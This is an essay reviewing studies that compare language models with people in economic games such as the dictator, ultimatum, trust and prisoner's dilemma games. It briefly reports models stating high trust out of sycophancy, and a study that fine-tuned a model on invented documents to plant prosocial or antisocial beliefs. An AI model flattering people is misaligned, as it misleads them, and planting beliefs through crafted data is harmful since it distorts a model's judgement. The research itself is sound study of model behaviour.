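A player who gives g in the dictator game should offer at least g in the ultimatum game, whether the player is selfish or kind. Any smaller offer leads to a split that the player likes less, and the responder is no more likely to accept it.

Only five of the ten models followed this pattern: GPT-3.5 Turbo (except at the largest sum), GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and Opus 4.1. The gaps for GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11 and 15 points, are close to the human gap. DeepSeek-R1 is a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of thought before it answers, so readers can see how the risk of rejection affects its offers. In one session with 20 rupees, its chain of thought included the points that a rational responder would accept 1 rupee and that people often reject less than 20 per cent, then went from a possible offer of 4 rupees to a final offer of 5. DeepSeek-R1's most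 common offer was still 1 rupee.

A model that offers the same share in both games hasn't necessarily overlooked the responder's power to refuse. An equal split is unlikely to be rejected, so a player who already gives half as a dictator, as GPT-4 did in the 2023 experiments, has little reason to offer more in the ultimatum game. It is stranger for a model to give more when the receiver can't refuse. In Polachek and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4 gave 49 per cent as a dictator but offered 22 per cent in the ultimatum game. GPT-4o, Kimi K1.5, Gemini 1.5 Pro and, at most sums, Sonnet 4.5 also gave more as dictators.

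Polachek and colleagues conclude that these models don't grasp the strategic side of the ultimatum game, but the instructions may also explain the result. Both versions recommend the minimum, and the ultimatum version adds the argument that a sensible responder will accept anything. A model that accepted this argument would have no reason to raise its offer to avoid rejection. If its preferences depended only on the final split, it should then offer exactly what it gives as a dictator, yet GPT-4 offered less than half of that. Perhaps the model followed advice more readily when the advice came with a reason. Or its preferences may depend on more than the final split, so that it gives more to a powerless receiver than to a responder who can reject the offer. An experiment with neutral instructions in both games would help to decide between these explanations. So would a comparison with human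 dictators who read the same text, which this study lacks.

### Dictators who give half

The tendency to give half is clearest in studies of the dictator game alone. In *Benevolent Dictators?*, Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025) gave models from eight companies ten neutral wordings of the game, ten times each. They also varied the sum, the unit (a currency, litres of water or kilograms of rice) and the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's request).

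Most models typically split the money equally, whatever the conditions. When they split it unequally, they usually gave away more than half. Grok 3 mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3 70B often gave away most of the money, while Qwen 2.5 7B was the only model that favoured itself more often than the other player. Gemini became more generous as the sum grew, whereas people tend to become less generous.

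One of the wordings tells the model that it has $10 and asks it to decide how to split the money between itself and a participant, which more or less implies that it will give some away. Polachek and colleagues' instructions lean towards keeping the money, and half of their models gave less than the human average of 28 per cent. How generous models appear in a study may depend a good deal on whether its instructions encourage giving. Einwiller and colleagues also had each model convert its own written answer into numbers, so errors in that step could have gone unnoticed.

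*Can Machines Think Like Humans?* (Ma, 2024) tested whether models' giving becomes more humanlike when they are assigned a person's identity. Ma ran 10,000 trials on each of ten models. Each trial assigned the model random traits, including age, sex, education, income, occupation and personality type. Ma also varied whether the recipient was a friend or a stranger and whether the dictator could take money as well as give it.

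Most models' gifts clustered at nothing and at half. People also chose these two amounts most often. In Engel's pooled data, 36 per cent of people gave nothing, 17 per cent gave half and 5 per cent gave everything. The remaining 42 per cent or so chose some other amount, which the models rarely did.

The invented identities had little consistent effect. GPT-4o's gifts showed no significant relation to any of the personal traits for which Ma reports results, including age, sex, education and personality type. Llama 3.1 405B was closer to people, responding in the same direction as they did on 10 of 14 factors. The situation had a more consistent effect across models than the identities did. Eight of the ten models gave more to a stranger they would meet afterwards, as people do. Some of the smaller models also made many arithmetic errors. Only 5 per cent of Qwen 2.5 7B's answers added up,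 compared with 96 per cent for Llama 3.1 70B, so the results for the weakest models come from a small and probably unrepresentative set of trials.

### Three modes of play

Araujo and Uhlig found the widest spread of ultimatum offers. They used sums of $10, $100, $1,000 and $10,000, and their prompts didn't suggest what to offer. They varied whether the model played for itself or advised a person, and whether the other player was a person or another AI. In separate sessions, they asked for the smallest share a responder should accept. The table shows the averages. The number in a model's name is its size in billions of parameters, the internal values that training adjusts.

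| Model | Average offer | Smallest acceptable share |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5% | 0.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.2% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 32B | 33.1% | 16.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.1% | 10.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 62.3% | 46.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.9% | 36.3% |

The two models that gave away more than half are the smallest of those whose size is known, so leading models may not make such offers. GPT-5 mini, the only one of the six that is a leading company's commercial model, came closest to the equilibrium prediction.

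Some of the averages don't reflect a typical choice. Llama 3.3 70B averaged 44 per cent, but it gave away about 92 per cent when it played for itself against another AI for $10, according to Araujo and Uhlig's regression estimates, and recommended about 20 per cent when it advised a person. Each tenfold increase in the sum to be divided also lowered Llama 3.2 3B's offers by about 13 percentage points and raised Gemma's by about 6, but hardly changed GPT-5 mini's.

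Araujo and Uhlig sort the choices into three modes:

- In "Spock mode", named after the logical character in *Star Trek*, the model follows the equilibrium prediction. It offers as little as possible and accepts almost anything.
- In "human mode", it offers something near an equal split and turns down low offers.
- In "altruistic mode", it gives away much more than half.

These modes describe choices more than types of model, because the same model could switch modes when the sum or the players changed.

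"Altruistic" may be the wrong word for the third mode. The models' written reasons for very generous offers mostly describe rejection as the main danger and generosity as a way to avoid it. Mistral, for example, advised a person to keep $1 out of $10 and give $9 to an AI, to improve the chance of ending up with something. But $9 is far too much to offer for this purpose. The students in Mei and colleagues' data accepted an equal split about 92 per cent of the time, so offering them $5 out of $10 would earn a proposer $4.60 on average, while offering $9 can't earn more than $1.

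Written reasons are weak evidence of what produced a choice, as Araujo and Uhlig warn, and some of these contain plain errors. A few describe the ultimatum game as zero-sum, although a rejection costs both players money. Others call a very generous split a Nash equilibrium, meaning a pair of strategies in which neither player gains by changing alone. Araujo and Uhlig list this as a mistake too, but it is defensible, because if the responder will reject anything less than $9, offering $9 is the proposer's best reply. However, the responder's threat isn't credible, which is why economists prefer backward induction.

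Araujo and Uhlig also considered whether models were in a "parrot mode", copying the results of published experiments, and saw little sign of it in the reasons the models gave. But in the examples Polachek and colleagues give of its thinking, DeepSeek-R1 refers to past ultimatum experiments, so memory of the literature probably influences some offers.

### What models accept

Four of the six models set a minimum acceptable offer below 20 per cent, so they would accept offers that people often reject. Llama 3.3 70B offered a lot on average and demanded little, like GPT-4 in the first large comparison. Llama 3.2 3B usually required at least half, but accepted almost anything when it played for itself against another AI.

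A model's stated minimum can be misleading, because the model may name a number without weighing what it would lose by rejecting an offer. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, tested for this by giving twelve small models fixed offers of between 10 and 50 points out of 100. The models played both the ordinary game and a version in which rejecting an offer earned them 40 points, so a responder trying to get the most points should reject anything below 40.

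In the second version, only a small version of DeepSeek-R1 used the right threshold for rejecting offers. It was also the only reasoning model of the twelve. Qwen3 8B accepted every offer in both versions, and so took 10 points when it could have had 40. Qwen3 32B rejected offers only in the second version, and only those up to 30 points. Bin Tareaf interprets this as a memorised human threshold, since people are known to reject offers below about a third of the total.

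Two other models rejected nearly every offer in the ordinary game, although the offers included equal splits. Dislike of inequality can't explain that, because in the Fehr–Schmidt model an equal split is worth 50 points to the responder and a rejection is worth nothing, however large α is. Before attributing a model's rejections to a preference for fairness, one would want to see that it accepts fair offers and changes its answer when rejection becomes more profitable.

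Bin Tareaf also measured how much the same twelve models gave. In the ultimatum game, eight offered between 47 and 60 per cent, three offered 20 to 22 per cent, and one matched the human average of 40 per cent. In the dictator game, none came within five points of the 28 per cent that people gave. These models are small, so the results are weak evidence about the leading systems, but they confirm that models differ widely.

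### The price of a bad offer

Generous offers cost the proposer money, and so do offers that are too low. Araujo and Uhlig combined both losses in one number:

share forgone = (best possible payoff − actual payoff) / best possible payoff.

They assumed that every human responder would accept 25 per cent and none would accept less, so the most a proposer could keep was 75 per cent. A proposer who offered half would keep 50 per cent, a third less than the best payoff, and one who offered 10 per cent would get nothing. For AI responders, they used the average minimum offer that the same model had set when playing the responder.

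When the models played for themselves against another AI, the share forgone ranged from 8 per cent for GPT-5 mini to 96 per cent for Llama 3.3 70B. Against people, GPT-5 mini's loss rose to about 60 per cent. It offered people less than 20 per cent on average, so under the 25 per cent rule most of its loss must have come from people rejecting offers that were too low. Araujo and Uhlig suggest that losses tend to be larger against people because training for helpfulness and politeness has gone too far, but that can't explain GPT-5 mini's loss.

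The DeepSeek model's worst result has the same cause. When it advised a person who faced an AI, it lost everything because it recommended offers of about 10 per cent, while as a responder in that situation it demanded between 13 and 27 per cent. With such a sharp cut-off, a small difference in the offer can turn a modest loss into a total one. People don't earn the maximum payoff by this measure either, since a proposer who makes the average human offer of 40 per cent forgoes a fifth of it.

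### The models of 2026

Evidence on newer models is less detailed. *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which came out in July 2026. Several of the researchers had worked on the first large comparison, and they again used human choices from the teaching platform MobLab. In one task, models must reproduce people's first moves in nine game roles, including the dictator and both roles in the ultimatum game.

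The newest models matched people poorly. The average distance between a model's choices and people's was 26.7 for Opus 5, 24.9 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 21.3 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, whereas the distance between two samples of people would be about 2. The older Claude Opus 4.6 scored 26.0, so the newer version was no closer to people. These distances are averaged over nine roles, some of which don't involve sharing, so they don't show whether the models give more or less than people.

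Huang and colleagues' results fit with the narrow range of answers in the earlier studies. Across nine prediction tasks, some of them personality surveys, the standard deviation of the best general-purpose models' answers was only 53 to 70 per cent of that for people. Centaur, a model trained on data from psychology experiments, reached 93 per cent. Huang and colleagues also trained two ordinary models on human behavioural data, which brought the distribution of their answers much closer to people's but improved predictions about individuals only slightly.

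## Do models trust others, and repay trust, as people do?

The trust game measures trust by how much the investor sends and trustworthiness by how much the receiver returns. The two needn't go together, since someone can be wary of strangers and still repay them well. In the older studies, chatbots sent strangers about as much as people do, but they differed from people, and from one another, in how much they returned.

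Suppose an investor sends all of her $10, so that the receiver gets $30. Her result then depends entirely on him:

| Receiver returns | Investor ends with | Receiver keeps | Investor's gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0 | $30 | −$10 |
| $5 | $5 | $25 | −$5 |
| $10 | $10 | $20 | none |
| $11 (about the human average) | $11 | $19 | +$1 |
| $15 | $15 | $15 | +$5 |

A receiver in a one-shot game gains nothing by returning money, so those who return it must be motivated by something like fairness, gratitude or generosity.

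### Three chatbots and 82 women

*Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning* (Ou, Eikmans and colleagues, 2025) compared ChatGPT-4, Claude and Google's Bard with 82 women who had played similar games in an earlier experiment on testosterone. Each player started with 12 points, and the investor could send 0, 4, 8 or 12. The researchers typed their prompts into the public chatbots between November 2023 and January 2024. The table shows average shares, some calculated from the study's reported percentage differences.

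| Player | One-shot: sent | One-shot: returned | Repeated, first round: sent | Repeated, first round: returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | about 50% | 17% | about 65% | 34% |
| ChatGPT-4 | about 50% | 32% | about 50% | 51% |
| Bard | about 50% | 27% | about 50% | 17% |
| Claude | about 50% | 23% | over 60% | 21% |

The returns look low because they are percentages of everything the receiver holds, including the receiver's own 12 points. An investor breaks even at 17 per cent if she sent 4 points, 22 per cent if she sent 8 and 25 per cent if she sent 12. The women's average return in the one-shot game was enough to repay only a 4-point transfer, whereas ChatGPT-4's would have given the investor a profit on any of the three.

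In the repeated game, the same partners met for up to six rounds. The women sent and returned more than in the one-shot game from the start, but ChatGPT-4 and Bard sent no more. Among the women, when a receiver returned 10 percentage points more, the investor sent about 14 points more in the next round. The chatbots barely reacted to returns, and Claude sent slightly less after a generous one. This may be partly because each chatbot played both sides of several games in a single request and never faced a separate partner.

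Ou and colleagues also told the chatbots to play as selfish or unselfish people. As selfish receivers in the one-shot game, Claude returned nothing, ChatGPT-4 returned 7 per cent and Bard returned 17 per cent. They were compared with the roughly 30 per cent of the women who had given away less than a tenth of their money in a dictator game, and who returned 18 per cent. Bard's figure is practically the same as theirs, although Ou and colleagues write that all three chatbots returned much less than people.

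As unselfish receivers, the chatbots returned between 37 and 50 per cent, while the more generous women returned 20 per cent. Stingy and generous women differed by only two points in how much they returned, but changing one word in the instructions shifted the chatbots' returns by 20 points or more.

### Trust, generosity or a taste for risk?

An investor may send money because they expect a return, want to be generous or like to gamble. Economists separate these motives by changing one feature of the game at a time. In *Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4, versions of GPT-3.5 and smaller open models on several of these variants. (This is a different Xie from the one who compared five companies' chatbots.) Each model played as 53 invented people and wrote out its beliefs, desires and intentions before choosing.

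Xie and colleagues counted a model as trusting if it sent a positive amount that it could afford and its written reasoning fitted the amount. This is a weak test, since a player who simply likes giving money away would pass. To count as humanlike, a model also had to adjust its choices to the game as people do, by sending more when the receiver could repay, trusting more often when the odds were better, and preferring trusting a person to taking a gamble. In repeated games, the amounts had to follow the fairly steady patterns that people show. GPT-4 met these conditions and the smaller models often didn't, so the researchers concluded that GPT-4 could be used to simulate human trust.

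GPT-4 looks less humanlike when the sizes of the effects are compared. The test for generosity repeats Cox's comparison of the trust game with a dictator game in which the gift is tripled. Cox's subjects sent $6.00 in the trust game and $3.60 in the dictator game, so about 40 per cent of what they sent depended on the chance of repayment. GPT-4 sent $6.90 and $6.30, a drop of only 9 per cent, which suggests that its investments were nearly all generosity. Xie and colleagues treat this result as humanlike because the difference has the same direction as in people and just reaches statistical significance. The simulation in *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents* (2025) also produced larger transfers when the receiver could repay, but here too the direction alone is little evidence of how humanlike the motives are.

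Testing for a taste for risk requires keeping the odds fixed and changing who decides. In a design by the economists Iris Bohnet and Richard Zeckhauser, both players get $10 if the investor declines to trust. If she trusts and the other player honours it, both get $15. If he betrays her, she gets $8 and he gets $22. With a probability p that he honours her trust, a player who cares only about her average earnings should trust when

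15p + 8(1 − p) > 10,

which means when p is above two sevenths, or about 29 per cent. In a second version, a chance device decides between the same two outcomes. The other player's possible payoffs are the same in both, so any difference in the odds that investors demand can't come from generosity or from a general dislike of risk. It reflects a fear of betrayal, which makes people less trusting. Xie and colleagues used both versions to show that GPT-4 trusted more often as p rose. That is evidence that GPT-4 took account of the odds, but not that it distinguished betrayal from bad luck.

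Another human experiment seems to show the opposite. When the chance of winning was 46 per cent, 54 per cent of people trusted another player, but only 29 per cent took a gamble with the same odds. GPT-4 trusted the other player in 72 per cent of cases and took the gamble in 21 per cent. However, no second person could benefit from the gamble, so generosity could explain the preference for trusting a person.

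The more recent *Social Priors* (Kumar, Eilender and Anderson, 2026) separates the motives better. It trained copies of the open model Qwen3-32B on invented documents about the users of AI chatbots. A "prosocial" version learned that users mostly want to help others, and an "antisocial" version learned that they mostly want to exploit others. Both versions saw a record of ten earlier exchanges in which the other player had returned either a lot or very little, then played the trust game with $10. In some games, a random device with the same record decided the return, but the other player still kept the rest of the money.

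| Record and who decides the return | Prosocial version sent | Antisocial version sent |
|---|---|---|
| Generous record, person | $8.60 | $7.30 |
| Generous record, device | $8.90 | $9.00 |
| Exploitative record, person | $4.30 | $0.08 |
| Exploitative record, device | $5.40 | $7.19 |

The antisocial version distrusted people in particular, since a dislike of risk or giving would have led it to send little to the device too. But the $7.19 it sent was a poor bet, because the device had returned very little. Perhaps it treated the device's past results as bad luck that need not continue. The prosocial version's $4.30 to an exploitative person was also odd, since it sent nothing after seeing only three such exchanges.

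Kumar and colleagues also asked how much the models expected back if they sent the full $10. Versions with similar expectations sent different amounts. When the partner was described as an AI-assistant user with a generous record, the prosocial and antisocial versions both expected about $15, but the prosocial version sent $8.60 and the antisocial version sent $3.70. In a second open model, OLMo, the antisocial version expected slightly more back from a stranger than the prosocial version did, but sent less. Kumar and colleagues had deliberately altered these models, so the amounts are weak evidence about ordinary chatbots. Still, the experiment shows that the amount a model sends isn't a reliable measure of whether it believes others will repay.

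Instructions can also make models take more risks. Li, Sedoc and Sundararajan (2025), in *Reasoning and the Trusting Behavior of DeepSeek and GPT*, gave models $10 to invest in each of ten rounds. Whatever a model sent was tripled, and it played with a program that always returned none, half or all of the tripled money. When told to be risk-seeking, OpenAI's o3-mini sent everything in every round to the program that returned nothing, and finished with nothing. DeepSeek-R1, given the same instruction, sent less and finished with 57 per cent of the $100 it could have kept.

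When told to maximise profit, o1-mini sent nothing to any of the programs. Against the program that returned half, it finished with $100 when it could have had $150. In an example of its reasoning, o1-mini described the game as one-shot, so this looks more like a misreading of the rules than distrust. DeepSeek-R1 considered testing the receiver with small amounts and earned 90 per cent of the maximum in the same condition.

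### Trust without money

Plebe (2026), in *Propensity to trust in Large Language Models*, argues that money games capture only a narrow part of trust. The player picks one of a few numbers, and the choice depends mainly on the risk and the expected return. At work, people decide whom to rely on by interpreting promises, requests and feedback, and language models work mostly in language. Plebe adds that some researchers think trust games confuse trust with risk preference, but doesn't take a side.

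Plebe gave 19 models three written scenarios in which they decided whether to entrust tasks to other agents and then learned how the agents had done. The agents differed in capability, reliability and willingness. Some models, such as GPT-4o-mini, used this information to decide whom to rely on. Llama 2 7B delegated freely regardless of the evidence, including to agents it should have avoided.

I find the argument persuasive, but the scenarios measure something different from the trust game and don't replace it. A receiver who holds $30 can always repay, so the investor only has to judge whether the receiver is willing to. Someone who delegates a task must also judge whether the other agent is competent. A model could be good at one of these judgements and bad at the other.

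Asking models how much they trust others is a poor substitute for either method. Plebe also gave the models a standard questionnaire, with statements such as "It is easy for me to trust others." Most scored high, though Llama 2 7B scored low, and the scores didn't predict whom the models relied on in the scenarios. Qwen 2.5 7B, for example, reported high trust but delegated cautiously. Buyl, Fettach and colleagues (2025), in *Building and Measuring Trust between Large Language Models*, similarly found that models' stated trust in a conversation partner was either barely correlated or strongly negatively correlated with less direct measures, including investments and openness to persuasion. They suspect that models state high trust largely out of sycophancy, the habit of telling others what they want to hear.

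### Newer models

In *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games*, Yan, Zhu and Zhu (2026) tested 20 models, including GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast. They showed each model five past exchanges and asked what share the next receiver would return. They then used its answer to generate five new exchanges, showed these to the model, and repeated the process 30 times. The starting examples gradually lose their influence, so the final answers should reflect what the model assumes about receivers in general.

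GPT-4.1's assumptions about returns were closest to the human results, which average 37 per cent. GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast expected lower returns. Yan and colleagues call these assumptions the models' trustworthiness, but the prompt asks the models to predict what other players will do. GPT-4.1's assumptions did help slightly in predicting its own returns when it played the receiver. The typical error was 0.119, compared with 0.127 using the human distribution.

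The best evidence on models released in 2026 is the benchmark by Huang and colleagues, which includes both roles in the trust game. Its prompts simply ask the model to play. The table shows, on a scale from 0 to 100, how far each model's choices were from those of people on the teaching platform MobLab.

| Model | Distance as investor | Distance as receiver |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 7.1 | 26.4 |
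| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.7 | 27.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25.0 | 29.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 37.3 | 18.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 57.8 | 22.8 |

These distances usually don't reveal whether a model sent more or less than people, but Gemini 3.1 Flash is an exception. People on the platform sent about $44 out of $100. A model that always sent nothing would therefore be about 44 points away from them, and one that always sent everything about 56. Gemini 3.1 Flash's distance of 57.8 roughly matches the second case, so it probably sent everything, or nearly everything, in almost every session. (The benchmark used a sample of these players, who may have sent slightly less than $44 on average.)

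GPT-5.6 Terra invested much as people do but behaved very differently from them as a receiver, while Opus 5 was closer to people as a receiver than as an investor. The instructions may contribute to these differences, because only the receiver is told that each player's goal is to earn more. The benchmark has no version of the trust game in which repayment is impossible or decided by a device, so it can't show whether Gemini 3.1 Flash trusted the receiver, wanted to be generous or ignored the risk.

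## Do models cooperate more than people in the prisoner's dilemma and public goods games?

Some models cooperate more than people, but others hardly cooperate at all. In the largest comparison so far, by Affonso, cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 to 71.5 per cent, with the usual human rate of 37 per cent near the middle. Many models also keep cooperating, or keep defecting, after a change in the game that would make people switch.

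Early results suggested that high cooperation was a general trait of language models, but they came from a handful of models made by two companies, and one of those models, Llama 3, was an exception. *Nicer than Humans* (Fontana, Pierri and Aiello, 2024) had three models play 100 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 cooperated more than a typical person and Llama 3 cooperated less, according to Teo's review, *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026). The same review describes a 2023 experiment in which GPT-3.5 cooperated in 65 per cent of one-shot games. In the first large comparison, GPT-4 cooperated 92 per cent of the time.

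### Twenty-five models and their partners

Affonso tested 25 models from seven companies on 38 games. The cooperation rate combines ten of these games: four versions of the prisoner's dilemma, three public goods games and three related games. One of the paper's figures labels the rates as prisoner's dilemma results, but they cover all ten games. Most games lasted ten rounds, and the prompt stated the number of rounds. The table shows ten of the models. The last column, calculated from the paper's counts, shows how often a model's partner had cooperated in the previous round.

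| Model | Played against | Cooperation rate | After partner cooperated | After partner defected | Partner had cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | programs | 71.5% | 92.8% | 4.5% | 72% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | programs and models | 56.8% | 83.6% | 0.3% | 62% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | programs | 56.2% | 77.5% | 2.8% | 67% |
| GPT-4.1 | programs | 53.7% | 72.2% | 1.5% | 68% |
| GPT-4o Mini | programs and models | 50.3% | 67.2% | 18.3% | 56% |
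| GPT-5.4 | programs | 48.4% | 64.8% | 4.8% | 66% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | programs and models | 39.8% | 68.5% | 5.1% | 50% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | programs and models | 19.9% | 14.3% | 22.2% | 37% |
| GPT-5 Mini | programs and models | 6.3% | 10.5% | 2.8% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Nano | programs and models | 1.5% | 2.1% | 1.0% | 31% |

The models didn't all play the same partners. Sixteen of them, mostly small and cheap, played one another, copies of themselves and simple programs with fixed strategies, such as always cooperating or copying the partner's last move. The plan was to run each pairing five times. The other nine, which include the most capable models, played only the programs, and only once in each condition. So the rate for Opus 4.6 is based on 72 games, and the rate for GPT-5 Nano on 378.

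This matters because most models cooperate mainly when their partner has just done so. After the first round, a model's cooperation rate is

q × (rate after cooperation) + (1 − q) × (rate after defection),

where q is the share of rounds in which the partner had just cooperated. For Opus 4.6, q was 0.72, which gives 68 per cent, and adding the first round, in which it always cooperated, brings the total to about 71.5. If q had been 0.31, as it was for GPT-5 Nano, the same habits would have produced a rate of only 38 per cent.

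That correction is too large, because some of the programs copy their partner, so Opus 4.6's partners cooperated partly because it did. GPT-5 Nano would have cooperated only about 2 per cent of the time even with partners who always cooperated. The ranking of the two models therefore holds, but the 48-fold difference in Affonso's abstract is partly due to differences between their partners.

The same problem affects the comparison of Anthropic's small and large models. Affonso suggests that the large model cooperates about 30 points more because it is more capable. But with partners as cooperative as those of Opus 4.6, Haiku 4.5 would have cooperated a little over half the time, so the partners may explain a third or more of the gap.

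Affonso also concludes that the company behind a model predicts cooperation better than the model's size or generation does, but supports this with averages and ranges, not a formal test. A calculation from the 25 rates shows that the company accounts for about 40 per cent of the variance between models. Whether a model played only against programs accounts for 36 per cent on its own, even though it divides the models into just two groups. Among models that faced the same programs, the company still seems to matter. Anthropic's four models cooperated 69 to 72 per cent of the time, OpenAI's three 23 to 54 per cent, and Google's two 36 and 56 per cent.

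Affonso's trust scores, which combine three games on a scale from 0 to 1, range from 0.03 for GPT-5 Nano to 0.66 for Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic's models average 0.57, Google's 0.44 and OpenAI's 0.40, a pattern similar to the one for cooperation. But Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.59 on trust while cooperating only 20 per cent of the time, so trust and cooperation need to be measured separately.

### Opposite trends at OpenAI and Google

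Affonso reports that cooperation fell from one generation of OpenAI's models to the next and rose across generations of Google's. The models behind these two trends all played against both programs and other models, so comparing them is fairer than comparing Opus 4.6 with GPT-5 Nano.

Among OpenAI's models, the cooperation rate fell from 50.3 per cent for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano, but the two differ in size as well as age. The rate also fell steeply within each size class, from 50.3 to 38.5 to 6.3 per cent for the "Mini" models and from 15.1 to 1.5 per cent for the "Nano" models. The defection rate less than doubled between GPT-4o Mini and GPT-5 Mini, because GPT-4o Mini already defected in about half of its choices. Affonso wrongly warns that a company making this upgrade would get a model that defects 33 times as often. The factor of 33 compares the cooperation rates of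 GPT-4o Mini and GPT-5 Nano.

Among OpenAI's larger models, the cooperation rate fell from 53.7 per cent for GPT-4.1 to 23.0 per cent for GPT-5.3, then rose to 48.4 per cent for GPT-5.4.

The cooperation rate of Google's Flash models rose from 8.3 per cent for Gemini 2.0 to 28.5 for Gemini 2.5 and 56.8 for Gemini 3. But Gemini 3.1 Pro, the newest Google model in the study, cooperated 35.7 per cent of the time, compared with 56.2 for Gemini 3 Pro. The size of that drop is uncertain because there were only about 60 games for each model. No one could have predicted how often either company's next model would cooperate from the rates of its earlier ones.

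### The last round

Gemini 3 Pro played the announced last round as a selfish player would. It cooperated 87 per cent of the time in the first round, 54 per cent in the ninth and never in the tenth. GPT-4.1's cooperation rate fell from 47 per cent to 1.5 per cent. The rates of three Anthropic models changed little. Opus 4.6 went from 56 to 57 per cent, Opus 4.5 went from 65 to 56, and Sonnet 4.6 stayed at 59. Sonnet 4.5 fell from 61 to 32 per cent.

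Affonso calls the Gemini models "strategic exploiters" and suggests that the Claude models treat cooperation as valuable in itself. The term "strategic exploiters" is harsh, since the experienced people in Embrey and colleagues' data behaved in much the same way.

There is also a simpler explanation for the Claude models' last-round cooperation. Opus 4.6 usually cooperated 92.8 per cent of the time with partners who had just cooperated and 4.5 per cent of the time with the rest. If it did the same in the last round, and 59 per cent of its partners had cooperated in the ninth, it would have cooperated 57 per cent of the time. The 59 per cent is plausible because several of the programs cooperate with anyone who cooperates with them. Against programs that always defect, Opus 4.6 would have cooperated about 5 per cent of the time. The 57 per cent figure therefore depends on the mix of programs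 and isn't comparable with the 10 to 20 per cent that Affonso gives for people, who played against other people who may also have been about to defect.

These models do differ from experienced people in how little the approaching end of the game changed their play. Affonso notes that their written reasoning mentions fairness and mutual benefit even in the last round, but accepts that they may not be applying backward induction. An older result supports that possibility. In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4 didn't change its play in the last round either, or when they varied the chance that the game would continue. They took this as a sign that it doesn't plan ahead. GPT-4 played harshly in their experiments, so a preference for cooperation is unlikely to explain why its play stayed the same.

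A clearer test would pair a model with a partner who has always cooperated, and compare games with and without an announced end. It would also check that the model can explain why its partner can't retaliate if it defects in the last round. If the model understood this and cooperated anyway, that would be much better evidence for Affonso's interpretation.

### After a partner defects

Akata and colleagues had GPT-4, two older OpenAI models, Claude 2 and Llama 2 70B play ten-round games. In their prisoner's dilemma, each player earned 8 points if both cooperated and 5 if both defected. If only one defected, that player earned 10 and the other got nothing. One partner was a program that defected in the first round and cooperated in every later round.

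GPT-4 cooperated until the program defected once, then never cooperated again. It finished with 90 points and the program with 10. If GPT-4 had forgiven the defection and kept cooperating, it would have earned 72 points and the program 82, raising their joint total from 100 to 154.

The researchers changed the labels, the order of the options, the units and the cover story, and the result nearly always held. When they told GPT-4 in advance that the other player would defect once and otherwise cooperate, it defected in every round. Constant defection earns the most against such a partner, so it is hard to tell whether GPT-4 was retaliating or maximising its score. But GPT-4 started cooperating again when they pointed out that players sometimes make mistakes, which also makes people more forgiving.

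These results conflict with those of Mei and colleagues, whose GPT-4 usually went back to cooperating in the third round even though its partner had defected twice. The two teams used different payoffs. Akata and colleagues also set the temperature to 0 and asked for a single letter, whereas Mei and colleagues used the default temperature and let the model write freely. We don't know which difference mattered, but GPT-4 can be called forgiving or unforgiving only in a particular set-up.

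Affonso sorts models by how they respond to defection. Affonso calls Opus 4.6 a "strict reciprocator", close to tit-for-tat, and the Gemini 3 models "grudge-holders", close to grim trigger, a strategy that never cooperates again after one defection. The classification rests largely on how often a model cooperates right after its partner defects, but tit-for-tat and grim trigger both defect at that point. They differ later, when a model holding a grudge would cooperate less often after its partner goes back to cooperating.

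Gemini 3 Pro's rate there is lower, at 77.5 per cent compared with 92.8 for Opus 4.6, but Gemini 3 Pro always defected in the last round, which supplies about a ninth of the observations. Without that round, its rate would be roughly 87 per cent, so most of the apparent grudge is last-round defection. The distinction between the groups is also slight, since GPT-4.1 meets the stated definition of a grudge-holder but appears in the table as a strict reciprocator.

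Unlike the other models, Llama 3.3 70B cooperated more often after its partner defected (22.2 per cent) than after its partner cooperated (14.3 per cent). Affonso points out that a partner could exploit this by defecting. But the pattern might come from pooling data from ten different games, if Llama cooperated more in the games where its partners tended to defect.

Akata and colleagues also had 195 people play ten rounds against GPT-4. The participants knew their partner might be a person or a machine, and they earned a bonus based on their points. About half played against the ordinary GPT-4, and the others played against a version that first predicted the person's next move and then chose its own. Mutual cooperation was slightly more common with the predicting version, but people scored about the same with both. People were also more likely to think the predicting version was human. No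 participant played against another person, so the experiment can't show whether GPT-4 cooperates more or less than people do with one another.

### Three small models and 121 games

The fairest comparisons give models and people the same payoffs. Cera Palatsi, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues (2025) did this in *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments*, using 121 one-shot games that more than 500 people had played at a games festival in Barcelona in 2014. In every game, each player got 10 points if both cooperated and 5 if both defected. If only one cooperated, the defector's payoff (T) ranged from 5 to 15 points across the games, and the cooperator's (S) from 0 to 10.

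People cooperated 48 per cent of the time on average. Mistral 7B (72 per cent) and Qwen 2.5 7B (57 per cent) cooperated more often than people, and Llama 3.1 8B (40 per cent) cooperated less often.

These averages are weak evidence about the prisoner's dilemma, because only 25 of the 121 games fit its strict definition, with T above 10 and S below 5. In another 25, cooperating earns more whatever the other player does, so even a selfish player would cooperate. Across all 121 games, the equilibrium prediction is 50 per cent cooperation, which is higher than the human average.

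Across games, Llama's cooperation rates had a correlation of 0.89 with people's, compared with 0.78 for the equilibrium prediction. Qwen was closer to the equilibrium than to people. Cera Palatsi and colleagues conclude that a suitably calibrated model can reproduce human cooperation without being given invented identities.

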